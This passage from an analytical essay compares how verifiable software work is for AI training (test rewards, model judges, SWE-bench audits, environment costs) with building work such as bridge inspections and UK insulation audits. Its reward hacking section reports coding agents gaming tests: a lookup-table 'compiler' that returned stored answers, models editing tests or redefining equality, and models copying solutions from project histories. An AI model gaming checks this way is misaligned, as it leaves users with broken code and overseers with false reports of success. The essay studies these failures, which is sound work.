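A better experiment starts from one model, keeps the tasks the same and changes only the reward. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Dockerless*. They built a judge that scores a model's patch (its proposed change to the code) without running the code. The judge receives the bug report, the patch and the programmer's original fix, writes two to four questions about the patch, and searches the repository for the answers. Given one correct and one incorrect patch from SWE-bench Verified, it scores the correct one higher 81% of the time. They then trained copies of the same model with three different rewards. The figures are percentages of issues solved.

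| Reward | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Older judge that doesn't search the repository | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Judge that searches the repository | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The model trained with test rewards scored highest on all three benchmarks, but its lead over the one trained with the new judge on SWE-bench Verified was only two tasks out of 500, which could easily be due to chance. Reinforcement learning of any kind added at most 3.6 points here, which left little room for the rewards to produce different results. The runs also differed in environment as well as reward, since the model trained on tests worked in full containers while the others worked in a bare system without the project's libraries.

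I would not read this as showing that training can do without tests.

Zeng and colleagues trained the judge on 3,700 issues for which they had already run tests, and kept only the practice judgements that agreed with the test results. What the judge learned still came from tests, and the judge then applied it to repositories that have none.

Shum and colleagues made a similar comparison with a reward model that had also learned from test results. Their model solved 51.8% of SWE-bench Verified after training with tests alone, and 54.8% after training with tests and the reward model together. The combination also did better on four other benchmarks. Training with the reward model alone led to faster progress at first but a weaker final result. *R2E-Gym* (2025) likewise found that tests and model judges have complementary strengths for choosing among finished attempts.

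The group formula suggests why combining tests with a reward model helps. When all eight attempts fail, tests alone give eight zeros, and the model learns nothing. A reward model might score the same attempts from 0.1 to 0.6, so training favors the nearly correct ones over the worst. This is the graded reward in Wei's list of conditions. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so if the scores are mostly noise, the noise changes the model as much as real differences in quality would. Shum and colleagues also trained with another reward model that was about as good at picking the best of several attempts, but its scores were a poor guide to how likely an attempt was to be correct. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the resulting model scored 15.0%, compared with 30.0% for the model trained on tests.

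Neither study had programmers score the attempts. Both compare rewards from tests with rewards from models that learned to predict test results, so they don't measure how a reward from human reviewers would perform on the same bugs.

The same method could in principle work for showers. A judge that predicts flood-test results from photographs would need labelled examples. Building and inspecting 3,700 floors at the $2,300 each assumed earlier would cost about $8.5 million. If customers were already paying for the floors, inspecting them at $300 each would cost about $1.1 million. The judge would also have the same weaknesses as the flood test.

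Developers can also replace tests with a stricter check. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based the reward on a program that checks whether code meets a formal specification for every possible input. For the date bug, this would cover every start date instead of only the few someone thought to test. Their model resolved 72.5% of unfamiliar issues, up from 59.6%, as graded by each project's hidden tests. In a separate comparison with otherwise identical settings, their reward also worked better than a plain pass-or-fail one.

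### What an environment costs

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports its costs in unusual detail. The team ran about 572,000 pull requests through a system of AI agents that wrote the container recipes and test scripts, ran them and repaired the failures. In about two weeks, 64 machines produced 45,320 working environments for $891,000, or about $20 each. The team then spent $576,000 sampling attempts and removing tasks that were too easy or impossible, which left roughly 9,000 environments. The total cost was therefore about $163 per usable environment.

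Companies that buy tasks pay more. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, though complex software engineering tasks can in rare cases cost $20,000. A website replica costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product such as Slack at around $300,000. A repository costs less because the developer only has to restore it.

These prices are higher than the $100 per task that the earlier comparison with shower floors assumed for preparation. Preparing the 625 tasks in that comparison would cost about $102,000 at $163 each, or $1.25 million at $2,000 each. The bill for the shower floors was about $23 million, so software is still at least 18 times cheaper, before counting the computing needed to produce the attempts. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize that this computing costs about $2,400 per task, which is more than the price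 of most tasks.

Running the environments also takes work. Each of Fu and colleagues' containers had four processor cores and up to 24 gigabytes of memory during checking. According to *SWE-World* (2026), storing, managing and distributing so many container images is a significant burden. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that careless construction can produce environments that never run the intended tests. One way to save money is to plant many artificial bugs in a few working repositories. *MEnvAgent* (2026) describes this method and contrasts it with its own use of real projects.

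The figures also come from the part of software that is easiest to check. Fu and colleagues got a working environment from about 8% of the pull requests they processed. Zeng and colleagues point out that many private and older code bases lack adequate tests or a reproducible setup. Work on a company's twenty-year-old billing system may be closer to trade work than to SWE-bench in how hard it is to check.

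### Where the experts come in

The expertise in a SWE-bench task comes mostly from the programmer who fixed the bug and wrote the test, usually years earlier and for other reasons. DeepSeek also relied on earlier human work for some of its contest problems, whose official tests were not public. A language model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, and kept those that exposed errors in known incorrect solutions. Both sets of solutions came from human contestants.

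For new tasks, companies pay experts to write the problem and a way to grade solutions. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered knowledge of the field more important for this than skill in machine learning, and they found quality control harder than recruitment. Sometimes a second expert attempts the task without seeing the answer, to confirm that it can be solved, and after that the experts are no longer needed.

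Developers vary in how often they reuse a task. The first DeepSeek run went through its questions about 1.6 times, with 16 attempts each time, or roughly 26 attempts per question. At that rate, a task would have to be used in about 40 runs to reach a thousand attempts. This is possible when several companies buy the same task and train successive models on it, but the saving comes as much from reuse across models as from any single run.

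There is little evidence for the claim that AI companies get cheap feedback on software because their own staff are software engineers. Barber and Denain report that the companies are building more environments themselves, to avoid paying suppliers' margins, to keep their priorities secret and to use their own expertise in areas such as AI research. In-house engineers therefore contribute, but nobody has measured whether they make feedback cheaper. The companies also buy many coding tasks from outside, and Fu and colleagues built tens of thousands of environments with an automated system. Patel and AJ add that reinforcement learning needs much larger engineering teams to set up than the first stage of training does. Engineers who use their own model all day probably notice its faults sooner than they would notice bad plumbing advice, but this is a guess with no figures to support it.

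### Whether abundant code explains the progress

The abundance of code on the internet is certainly part of why models became good at programming, and a rival explanation is that it is the main reason and tests had little to do with it. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its base model had been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Without that training, most groups of attempts would contain no pass, and the advantages in those groups would all be zero.

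But data alone can't explain the differences between models that started with the same data. Shum and colleagues' runs all started from the same base model, but a bad reward halved the score on Terminal Bench. Zeng and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to imitate recorded attempts at fixing bugs. Training on all 16,000 attempts left its score on SWE-bench Multilingual unchanged at 41.3%. A random 4,000 raised it to 44.3%, and the 4,000 that their judge rated highest raised it to 47.7%. A set of 4,000 attempts collected in full containers raised it to 48.3%. Checking the examples better helped more than adding examples, although these were attempts by a model, not the human-written code in the rival explanation.

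Fu and colleagues offer weaker evidence of the same kind. Their 32-billion-parameter model, built on a general base model, solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best comparable model built on a code-specialised base solved 61.4%. They conclude that good training environments can make up for a base model's lack of specialised training on code. But the two models came from different research groups with different training methods, the gap is one percentage point, and the general model was also trained on plenty of code.

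The two explanations are also hard to separate because public code supplies both the text a model reads in training and the tests used to reward it. Each of the 807,693 environments in *SWE-Universe* began as a public pull request. Plumbers publish manuals and videos, but there is no public archive of shower repairs in which each entry includes the fault, the repair and a test that anyone can rerun on both the broken and the repaired shower. To separate the effects, a developer would have to vary the amount of code in the first stage of training independently of the quality of the reward in the second, which none of these experiments did.

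## Audits and expert reviews of code that passed its tests

Almost all the figures from the training experiments are test scores, so they can't show whether code that passes its tests is good. In *Why Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain*, the blogger Michael Timbs argues that passing tests proves much less than people assume, and that people who call software easy to verify confuse verifying with checking.

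### Checking the code and choosing what to build

According to Timbs, compilers, tests and even formal proofs can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification describes what anyone needs. If a product manager asks that users be able to save their work, the engineer still has to decide what happens when a user is offline, how long the program keeps trying, and which version is kept if two people save at once. A test can confirm that the program does what the engineer chose, but not that the choices were right, and the date test has the same weakness.

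Timbs expects training to make this worse, because reinforcement learning finds the easiest way to pass the test. That may be a line of code that treats customer number 543 as an exception, which makes the program harder to understand. A developer can add speed requirements, penalties for complexity or a formal specification to the reward. Timbs agrees that this helps, but regards working out what to add as the hard part of engineering. The objection applies even to the proof-based reward that Ma and colleagues used, since a program could be proved to meet a specification that gives every customer the wrong renewal date.

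Timbs offers reasoning but no measurements, and accepts that other kinds of engineering have the same problem. For example, a shower can pass its flood test and still have its door on the wrong side. The objection is a reason to distrust test scores, but it doesn't show that building work is easier to verify than software. Reviewers can read code that has passed its tests and measure how much to distrust the scores.

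### METR's maintainers

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, paid four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers are the programmers who decide which changes to merge into a project's main version. Two of the four came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest, all of which are in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Five models had written the patches, which covered 95 issues. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

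The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they would at work, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one. It also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. As a baseline, the maintainers reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before and accepted only 68%. On average they rated those human patches as 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters. To adjust for the rejected human patches, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 50%.

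After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score on average, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. METR's error bars understate the uncertainty in the adjustment because they leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points.

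The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or didn't follow the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the problem. Acceptance hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts that would have failed the tests with the older model now passed them and fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

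These counts allow a rough estimate of t and f, the rates at which a verifier passes good and bad work. Out of every 100 attempts, about 56 passed the tests, and after the adjustment about 32 of those 56 deserved merging. METR also had maintainers review the 31 failed patches, and they found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of the 27 issues covered. At that rate, one or two of the 44 failures would have been good. The tests therefore passed about 32 of 34 good attempts (t ≈ 0.95) and 24 of 66 bad ones (f ≈ 0.36), a gap of about 0.6.

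By the square rule, tests with that gap need about three times as many checks as a perfect verifier. That penalty is small compared with the cost of a shower floor. But the square rule covers only random errors, and many of the tests' errors aren't random. The tests don't check whether a patch follows the project's conventions, so running them more often would not teach a model to follow those conventions.

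Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. It thinks better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. METR found that acceptance had risen about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but considers this weak evidence. The difference falls to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, among only the models that led the field at their release.

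### Newer models

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now several generations old. The online discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* included a complaint that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any later model, and no direct replication seems to have appeared since. The later evidence comes from benchmarks intended to put the maintainer's judgement in writing.

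*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores for each model, one for passing tests of behaviour and one that also counts code quality. Claude Opus 5 scored 62.1% on the first and 34.7% on the second, so about 56% of its passing solutions also passed the quality check. The adjusted share in METR's study was about 57%. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks are different and two language models judged the quality, but it gives no sign that newer models have closed the gap.

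*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more labor-intensive approach. Their company, Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, recruited more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. Much of that time went into defining "blockers", faults that would stop a merge. Any solution with a blocker scores zero. In one task, the model has to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so a test of the current output can't detect the fault. But if somebody later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line will go there.

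Claude Opus 5.5 has the best score on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), at 45.5%. The score is an average of rubric points on deliberately difficult tasks, so it can't be compared directly with METR's merge rates.

Records of real merges cover more cases but are harder to interpret, because projects don't reject changes only for bad code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make programs faster, found that projects merged 41% of those written by AI agents and 80% of those written by people. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent changes reflected a clear failure by the agent. Other common reasons for rejection include somebody else having already fixed the problem.

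Merged code isn't always tested either. In most of the merged speed fixes, the accompanying tests also pass on the old, slow code, so they provide no evidence that the fix works. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes that agents had made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks or none. The classification is based on the form of the code, so it may miss checks elsewhere in the file. These weaknesses can affect training because developers turn merged changes into training environments, though the usual trial run would at least remove tests that pass on both the old and new code.

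### OpenAI's two audits

METR looked mainly at patches that had passed, while OpenAI started with failures and mostly found the opposite error, tests that rejected correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviews found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had previously put the error rate at 5–10%.

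The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the description mentions only one.

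METR found hardly any good patches among those that failed the tests, which seems to contradict this. METR checked only 27 issues, which may partly explain the difference. The two groups also used different standards. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a correct solution could fail the tests, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge a particular patch.

OpenAI also found signs that the models' training data had included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one task, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, as well as the software version that introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

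On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark. An automatic filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the repository, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 broken. From these two counts, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the full set and reports that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

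OpenAI sorts the faults into four types. The examples below apply them to the date bug.

| Fault | How it might look in the date bug | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test calls a function by a name the bug report never gives | False fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The test also expects a reminder email that the report doesn't mention | False fail |
| Misleading prompt | The report asks for 1 March and the test expects 28 February | False fail |
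| Low-coverage test | The test tries only 2024, so a fix for that one year passes | False pass |

Three of the four types of fault mostly make good work fail. In training, such tasks mostly waste computing. Low-coverage tests are more dangerous because they reward incomplete work. The two methods also differed most on low coverage, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The true share could be higher, because a filter designed to explain failures may miss a task that every model passes.

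The 80.3% pass rate is evidence of false passes or leaked answers. If 30% of the tasks were broken and nobody could pass them, no model could score above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of these will have been low-coverage tasks, and in others the model may have guessed the missing detail or copied a solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

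### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a weakness in the verifier without doing the job. In an example from *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent could see one set of tests, but the researchers held back a second set that combined the features tested in the first.

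In one run, the agent put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the stored answers, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program managing the run kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score.

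How often models pass tests without doing what was asked depends heavily on the task and the instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification and told models to follow the specification, so they could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the short programming problems altered in the same way. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

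Simple precautions made a large difference. On short problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with instructions to stop and report faulty tests. On repository tasks, hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, but models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. The training environments described earlier hide the new tests, which protects against models editing them but not against low coverage.

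The rates from *ImpossibleBench* come from tasks with no legitimate way to pass, so they overstate how often models hack tasks in normal work. Ehrenberg removed 12 of 100 ordinary tasks from an earlier ranking because at least one leading model had successfully hacked each of them. The rate per attempt must have been lower than 12%, since a single successful hack was enough to remove a task. Training can raise the rate. Zhao and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark in which reinforcement learning increased exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

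Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped records couldn't find columns that the code for joining two tables had added. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but an inexperienced programmer could make the same mistake without thinking about the tests. The difference between visible and hidden scores grew by about 28 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

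Adding tests of combined features didn't reliably reduce the difference. It fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler.

### Digital work without a quick test

Production engineering is the work of keeping live software services running. *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* (Beckett, 2026) points out that much of this work has no quick test, even though it takes place entirely on computers. One example is spreading a database across more machines while customers are using it. The job takes hours, and the same change may be harmless or disastrous depending on how busy the service is and what else is failing.

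In 2017, an Amazon operator mistyped one entry in a command while following an established procedure to remove a few servers from the company's storage service. The command removed far more servers than intended, including some that two other parts of the service needed, and restarting those parts took hours. The danger came from the typing error and the state of the live system, so reading the procedure beforehand would not have revealed it.

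On Karpathy's three conditions, this work looks more like the shower than the date bug. Engineers can't reset a live service to the same traffic and faults, each attempt takes hours, and judging the result requires an expert who knows what else was happening that day. A simulation would have to reproduce the traffic and the partial failures, and Beckett considers that enormously expensive.

Some parts of the job, such as forecasting how many servers a service will need or finding errors in its settings, have checkable answers, and Beckett expects AI tools to advance fastest there. Engineers can also create a check by releasing a change to a small share of users and comparing their error rate with everyone else's, though this puts real customers at risk.

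If models are much worse at production engineering than at writing code, their progress in software can't be explained just by the work being digital. Employing experts can't be a sufficient explanation either, since AI companies run large services and presumably have plenty of production engineers. Beckett asserts that models struggle with this work but doesn't measure it. Models also have less public material to learn from, because companies have good reasons to keep their operating procedures private. Beckett replies that this shortage is partly due to the lack of a test, since nobody can easily label which past decisions were good.

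### Reopening the same code

The audits found these faults by going back to stored code. METR restored repositories to their state years earlier and gave maintainers patches to review. OpenAI's five engineers could each judge the same task independently, and its agents could rerun the tests repeatedly. However, Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its machines.

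Rechecking code can also expose mistakes by human experts. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle errors in the merged version. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainer. Engineers at the delivery company DoorDash, who were building a benchmark for automated code review, found that human reviewers' labels were often wrong. Where the reviewers, the original findings and an AI judge disagreed, the engineers reread the evidence and decided by hand. They then froze the set of cases so that they could test every later version of the tool on the same ones.

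Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every public ranking of coding models to include a record of such audits, with a second score on the tasks that pass them. A developer who trains a model on test results can use the same audits to fix weak tests and rescore old attempts, as long as someone kept the code from those attempts.

None of this fully answers Timbs, because rereading code cannot show whether customers wanted the feature. But reviewers can still find a fault that a bad test missed, because ten experts can examine the same code, even a year later. Five plumbers could not each open the same shower floor, because the first would probably damage the liner.

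## Inspection trials and audits of real building work

Inspectors can examine a bridge without damaging it, so researchers can send many of them in turn to the same bridge and compare the results. The US Federal Highway Administration did this between 1998 and 2000. States had inspected their bridges to a national standard since 1971, mostly by eye, but nobody had thoroughly studied how reliable those inspections were.

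### Forty-nine inspectors and seven bridges

The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) reports a trial in which 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven test bridges, all with the same information, instructions and tools. The researchers also tested the inspectors' eyesight, questioned them about their work and recorded conditions such as the light.

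In a routine inspection, the inspector rates the condition of each main part of the bridge from 0 to 9. The parts are the deck that carries the road, the superstructure that holds up the deck, and the substructure underneath. The Federal Highway Administration uses these ratings to divide money among the states and to decide whether a repair qualifies for federal aid.

Inspectors gave the same part up to five different ratings, half the scale. The researchers predicted that 68% of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. If the errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is one point, and two inspectors rating the same deck would differ by more than two points about one time in six. Experts on code also disagree. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

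Ratings that disagree this much could still be used as a reward. If one bridge really is a point better than another and one inspector rates each, the better bridge would get the higher rating about 76% of the time. Averaging the ratings of four inspectors at each bridge would raise that to about 92%, provided their errors are unrelated.

Some of the errors are probably unrelated from one inspector to the next, because ratings varied with eyesight, fear of traffic and feeling rushed, which differ from person to person. But ratings also varied with the light, which may be poor for everyone who visits a particular bridge, and adding inspectors can't average that out. These correlations come from a small group, so they suggest causes but don't prove them.

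The results were much worse for in-depth inspections, which are close-up searches for particular defects, such as cracks in welds. The Federal Highway Administration concluded that inspectors using only their eyes were unlikely to find the defects they were looking for, and might find nothing that a routine inspection would have missed. In one task, the more thorough inspectors were more likely to notice signs of weld cracks. Taking longer, using a flashlight and being comfortable with heights may also have helped.

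Missed cracks harm training more than noisy ratings do. If most cracked welds pass inspection, a welding robot would get almost the same reward for a cracked weld as for a sound one.

Layers of concrete can separate inside a bridge deck. An inspector can find the hollow places by tapping the surface or dragging a chain across it and listening, but only a few teams did this as part of a routine inspection, and the results varied a great deal.

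### From bridges to houses

UTRC, a university transport research centre in New York, called the trial the only measure of bridge inspectors' reliability then available, but doubted that the results applied to New York State because the state had a strong inspection programme of its own. It set out to measure the variation there separately. The trial's percentages may not hold even for bridges in another state, so they shouldn't be applied directly to bathrooms.

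Some parts of a house should be easier to judge than a bridge. Routine bridge inspections rely heavily on subjective assessments, according to *Routine Highway Bridge Inspection Condition Documentation Accuracy and Reliability*, a journal article on the same trial. A bridge inspector has to judge how far a structure has decayed, often from an awkward position beside traffic. A building inspector usually compares new work with a written rule and can check many points with a tape measure. I expect two plumbing inspectors to agree on the width of a shower much more often than two bridge inspectors agree on the condition of a deck.

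The in-depth result is more worrying for houses. The bridge inspectors were looking for defects they could in principle see, and they were probably more careful because they knew researchers were studying them. In a house, much of the work that matters is concealed, and the inspector may have only a few minutes.

### Audits of 758 homes

British surveyors have inspected several thousand houses because of a scandal over home insulation. Under the Energy Company Obligation, the government requires energy suppliers to pay for insulation and heating improvements, mainly for people on low incomes, and customers cover the cost through their bills. Two such schemes, ECO4 and the Great British Insulation Scheme, had paid for £4.2 billion of work in 304,500 homes by March 2025. About 28,000 of those homes had external wall insulation, where the installer fixes boards to the outside of the house and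 covers them with render. Another 45,200 had internal wall insulation, which goes on the room side of the wall.

Auditors visited a random sample of these homes between June and August 2025, according to *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The table gives the worst fault the auditors found in each home.

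| Worst fault in the home | External insulation (378 homes) | Internal insulation (380 homes) |
|---|---|---|
| Major, with an immediate risk to health or safety | 6% | 2% |
| Major, affecting the insulation's performance | 92% | 27% |
| Minor, possibly affecting performance over time | 1% | 35% |
| None | 1% | 35% |

Audits by chartered surveyors found major faults in 98% of the external insulation jobs and 29% of the internal ones. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Solid wall insulation installed under ECO4 and GBIS* (2025) gives 95% confidence intervals of 96–99% for the external rate and 25–34% for the internal one. Across all the homes insulated before mid-January 2025, these rates imply that 22,000 to 23,000 had faulty external insulation and 9,000 to 13,000 had faulty internal insulation.

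Those intervals account for random sampling error but not for bias from households that were not inspected. The auditors tried 3,798 households, reached 1,186 and inspected 758, or one in five. People with damp walls may have been more willing to let a surveyor in, but this could hardly explain the external figure. Even if only 38% of the uninspected homes had major faults, the overall rate would still be about half.

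The intervals also don't account for mistakes by the surveyors. The published results don't include a test in which two surveyors independently judged the same house, as the bridge inspectors had done with the same bridges. The share of homes with external insulation in the most serious category fell from 10% to 6% once DESNZ allowed for problems that needed no work at the home, which suggests that the surveyors' classifications were not always final. The reclassified homes still counted as having a major fault, so the total stayed at 98%.

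The word "major" covers a wide range of faults. INCA's *National Audit Office Report*, from the trade association for external wall insulation, reproduces a breakdown of the recorded faults that the association obtained from Ofgem, the energy regulator. The largest group, at 10% of external faults, was a risk of thermal bridging, where heat escapes through a gap or weak point. Others involved the junction between wall and roof, windowsills, loose cables, and improperly refitted gutters. About 8% were missing documents, such as proof of a roofer's competence. Because one house can have many faults, these shares of faults don't show how many homes would have passed if the surveyors had ignored paperwork.

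INCA objects that a "risk" is not an actual defect. It also argues that, because the industry's guide to these details changed in August 2024, auditors should judge earlier jobs by the earlier version. A DESNZ spokesperson, quoted by Inside Housing, denied that there were widespread health and safety risks and said that most of the affected homes might just be less energy efficient than they should be. Both objections concern how serious the faults are and give little reason to think that the work met the standard.

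These audits of external insulation mostly describe faults that anyone with the right training could have seen on the day the installer left, such as a loose cable, a missing gutter or a short roof overhang. Finding them didn't require opening the wall, although the insulation does hide some parts, such as the fixings behind the boards.

### Two auditors, two answers

Certification bodies, the companies that certify installers, had completed 4,703 of their own audits of external insulation. They found major faults affecting performance in only about half of the homes, compared with 92% in the random sample. TrustMark, the not-for-profit company that runs the quality system, had audited 1,794 homes with external insulation. Its results were similar to those from the random sample, although it had targeted riskier projects.

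Ofgem was still investigating the difference when the National Audit Office published its report. Part of the difference may be because certification bodies checked each installation on its own, while the other auditors checked whether it suited the whole house.

Suppose, though, that an auditor passes every sound home and half of the faulty ones. Out of 100 homes with external insulation, 98 are faulty and two are sound. The auditor passes 49 faulty homes and both sound ones, so only 4% of the homes that pass are sound. If only 12 homes in 100 were faulty, the same auditor would pass six faulty homes and 88 sound ones, so 94% of the homes that passed would be sound. A householder therefore needs some idea of how common faults are to interpret a pass.

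### Three years without a warning

The government introduced the quality system in 2021, after a review of problems in earlier schemes. Several people were supposed to check each project. An assessor visited the home and calculated its energy rating, a designer chose the improvements, and a coordinator planned and managed the job. The installer photographed the work. The coordinator then sent the plans and evidence to TrustMark, which received more than 30 forms per project. TrustMark and the certification bodies each inspected a sample of finished homes.

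TrustMark formally warned the government about external insulation in October 2024 and about internal insulation a month later. Its chief executive, Simon Ayers, told MPs in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that TrustMark had been discussing its audit findings with officials at weekly meetings since late 2022. The meetings were informal, and Ayers thought there were probably no minutes.

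The coordinator was best placed to notice a bad job early. But installers often hired and paid the coordinators, and sometimes the two worked for the same business, so a coordinator who rejected work risked losing a customer. Until officials agreed a revision in April 2025, the standard did not require coordinators to visit the site, so they could approve a wall from photographs and forms.

According to Ayers, there could be four to six layers of subcontractors below the certified installer. The certificate belonged to that business, and the people fixing the boards might never have shown anyone that they could do the work.

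The certification bodies had to audit 3% to 7% of each installer's external jobs and 4% to 10% of its internal ones, depending on the installer's earlier results. New installers started at the lowest rate. An installer could therefore keep its rate down by moving to another certification body or registering with several at once, since each body would have little record of its earlier work. The certification bodies' records showed fewer installations than TrustMark's database did, and the National Audit Office suggests that installers may have under-reported their work to reduce the number of audits.

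Too few audits can't be the whole explanation, however. If 98% of homes are faulty, ten random visits will almost certainly find at least nine faulty ones. Three per cent of 28,000 external jobs is 840 audits, and even auditors who missed half the faults would have recorded about 400 failures. The evidence probably existed, but it was hard to combine because TrustMark and the certification bodies classified faults differently until March 2025. TrustMark funded itself mainly through a £45 fee on each installation, and its tools for analysing the data were not all working until the second half of 2024. By then the number of ECO4 installations per year had more than tripled.

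Once TrustMark recognised the risk, it carried out 1,100 audits in two months. DESNZ committed £1.5 million to outside audit contracts over two financial years. Even if all of that had gone on the 758 random audits, each would have cost about £2,000, and the contracts probably covered other visits too. So visiting a few hundred installations is quite an affordable way to measure the quality of thousands.

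Training a robot on surveyors' inspections would take far more visits than testing it, since 758 visits would have covered less than two of the 10,400 steps in the first DeepSeek-R1 run. A developer could afford to have surveyors check whether a robot insulates walls well, but not to send one to every wall it insulates during training.

### What it cost an installer to be caught

A low audit rate does much more harm as a deterrent than as a measurement. TrustMark expected most repairs to external insulation to cost between £5,000 and £18,000 if somebody did them before serious damage set in. Suppose that paying for the repair is the only penalty for a bad job. The expected penalty is then

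share of jobs audited × chance that the audit finds the fault × cost of repair.

| Share of jobs audited | Expected penalty if audits find every fault | Expected penalty if audits find half |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | £150–540 | £75–270 |
| 7% | £350–1,260 | £175–630 |
| 20% | £1,000–3,600 | £500–1,800 |
| 100% | £5,000–18,000 | £2,500–9,000 |

At the lowest audit rate, an installer who saved £600 by skipping the work around the roof edge would profit on average, even if auditors found every fault. The National Audit Office thinks some installers may have found it cheaper to repair the few jobs auditors visited than to do every job properly. DESNZ raised the audit rate for external insulation to 20% in December 2024, which would have made skipping the £600 of work unprofitable on average if auditors found every fault.

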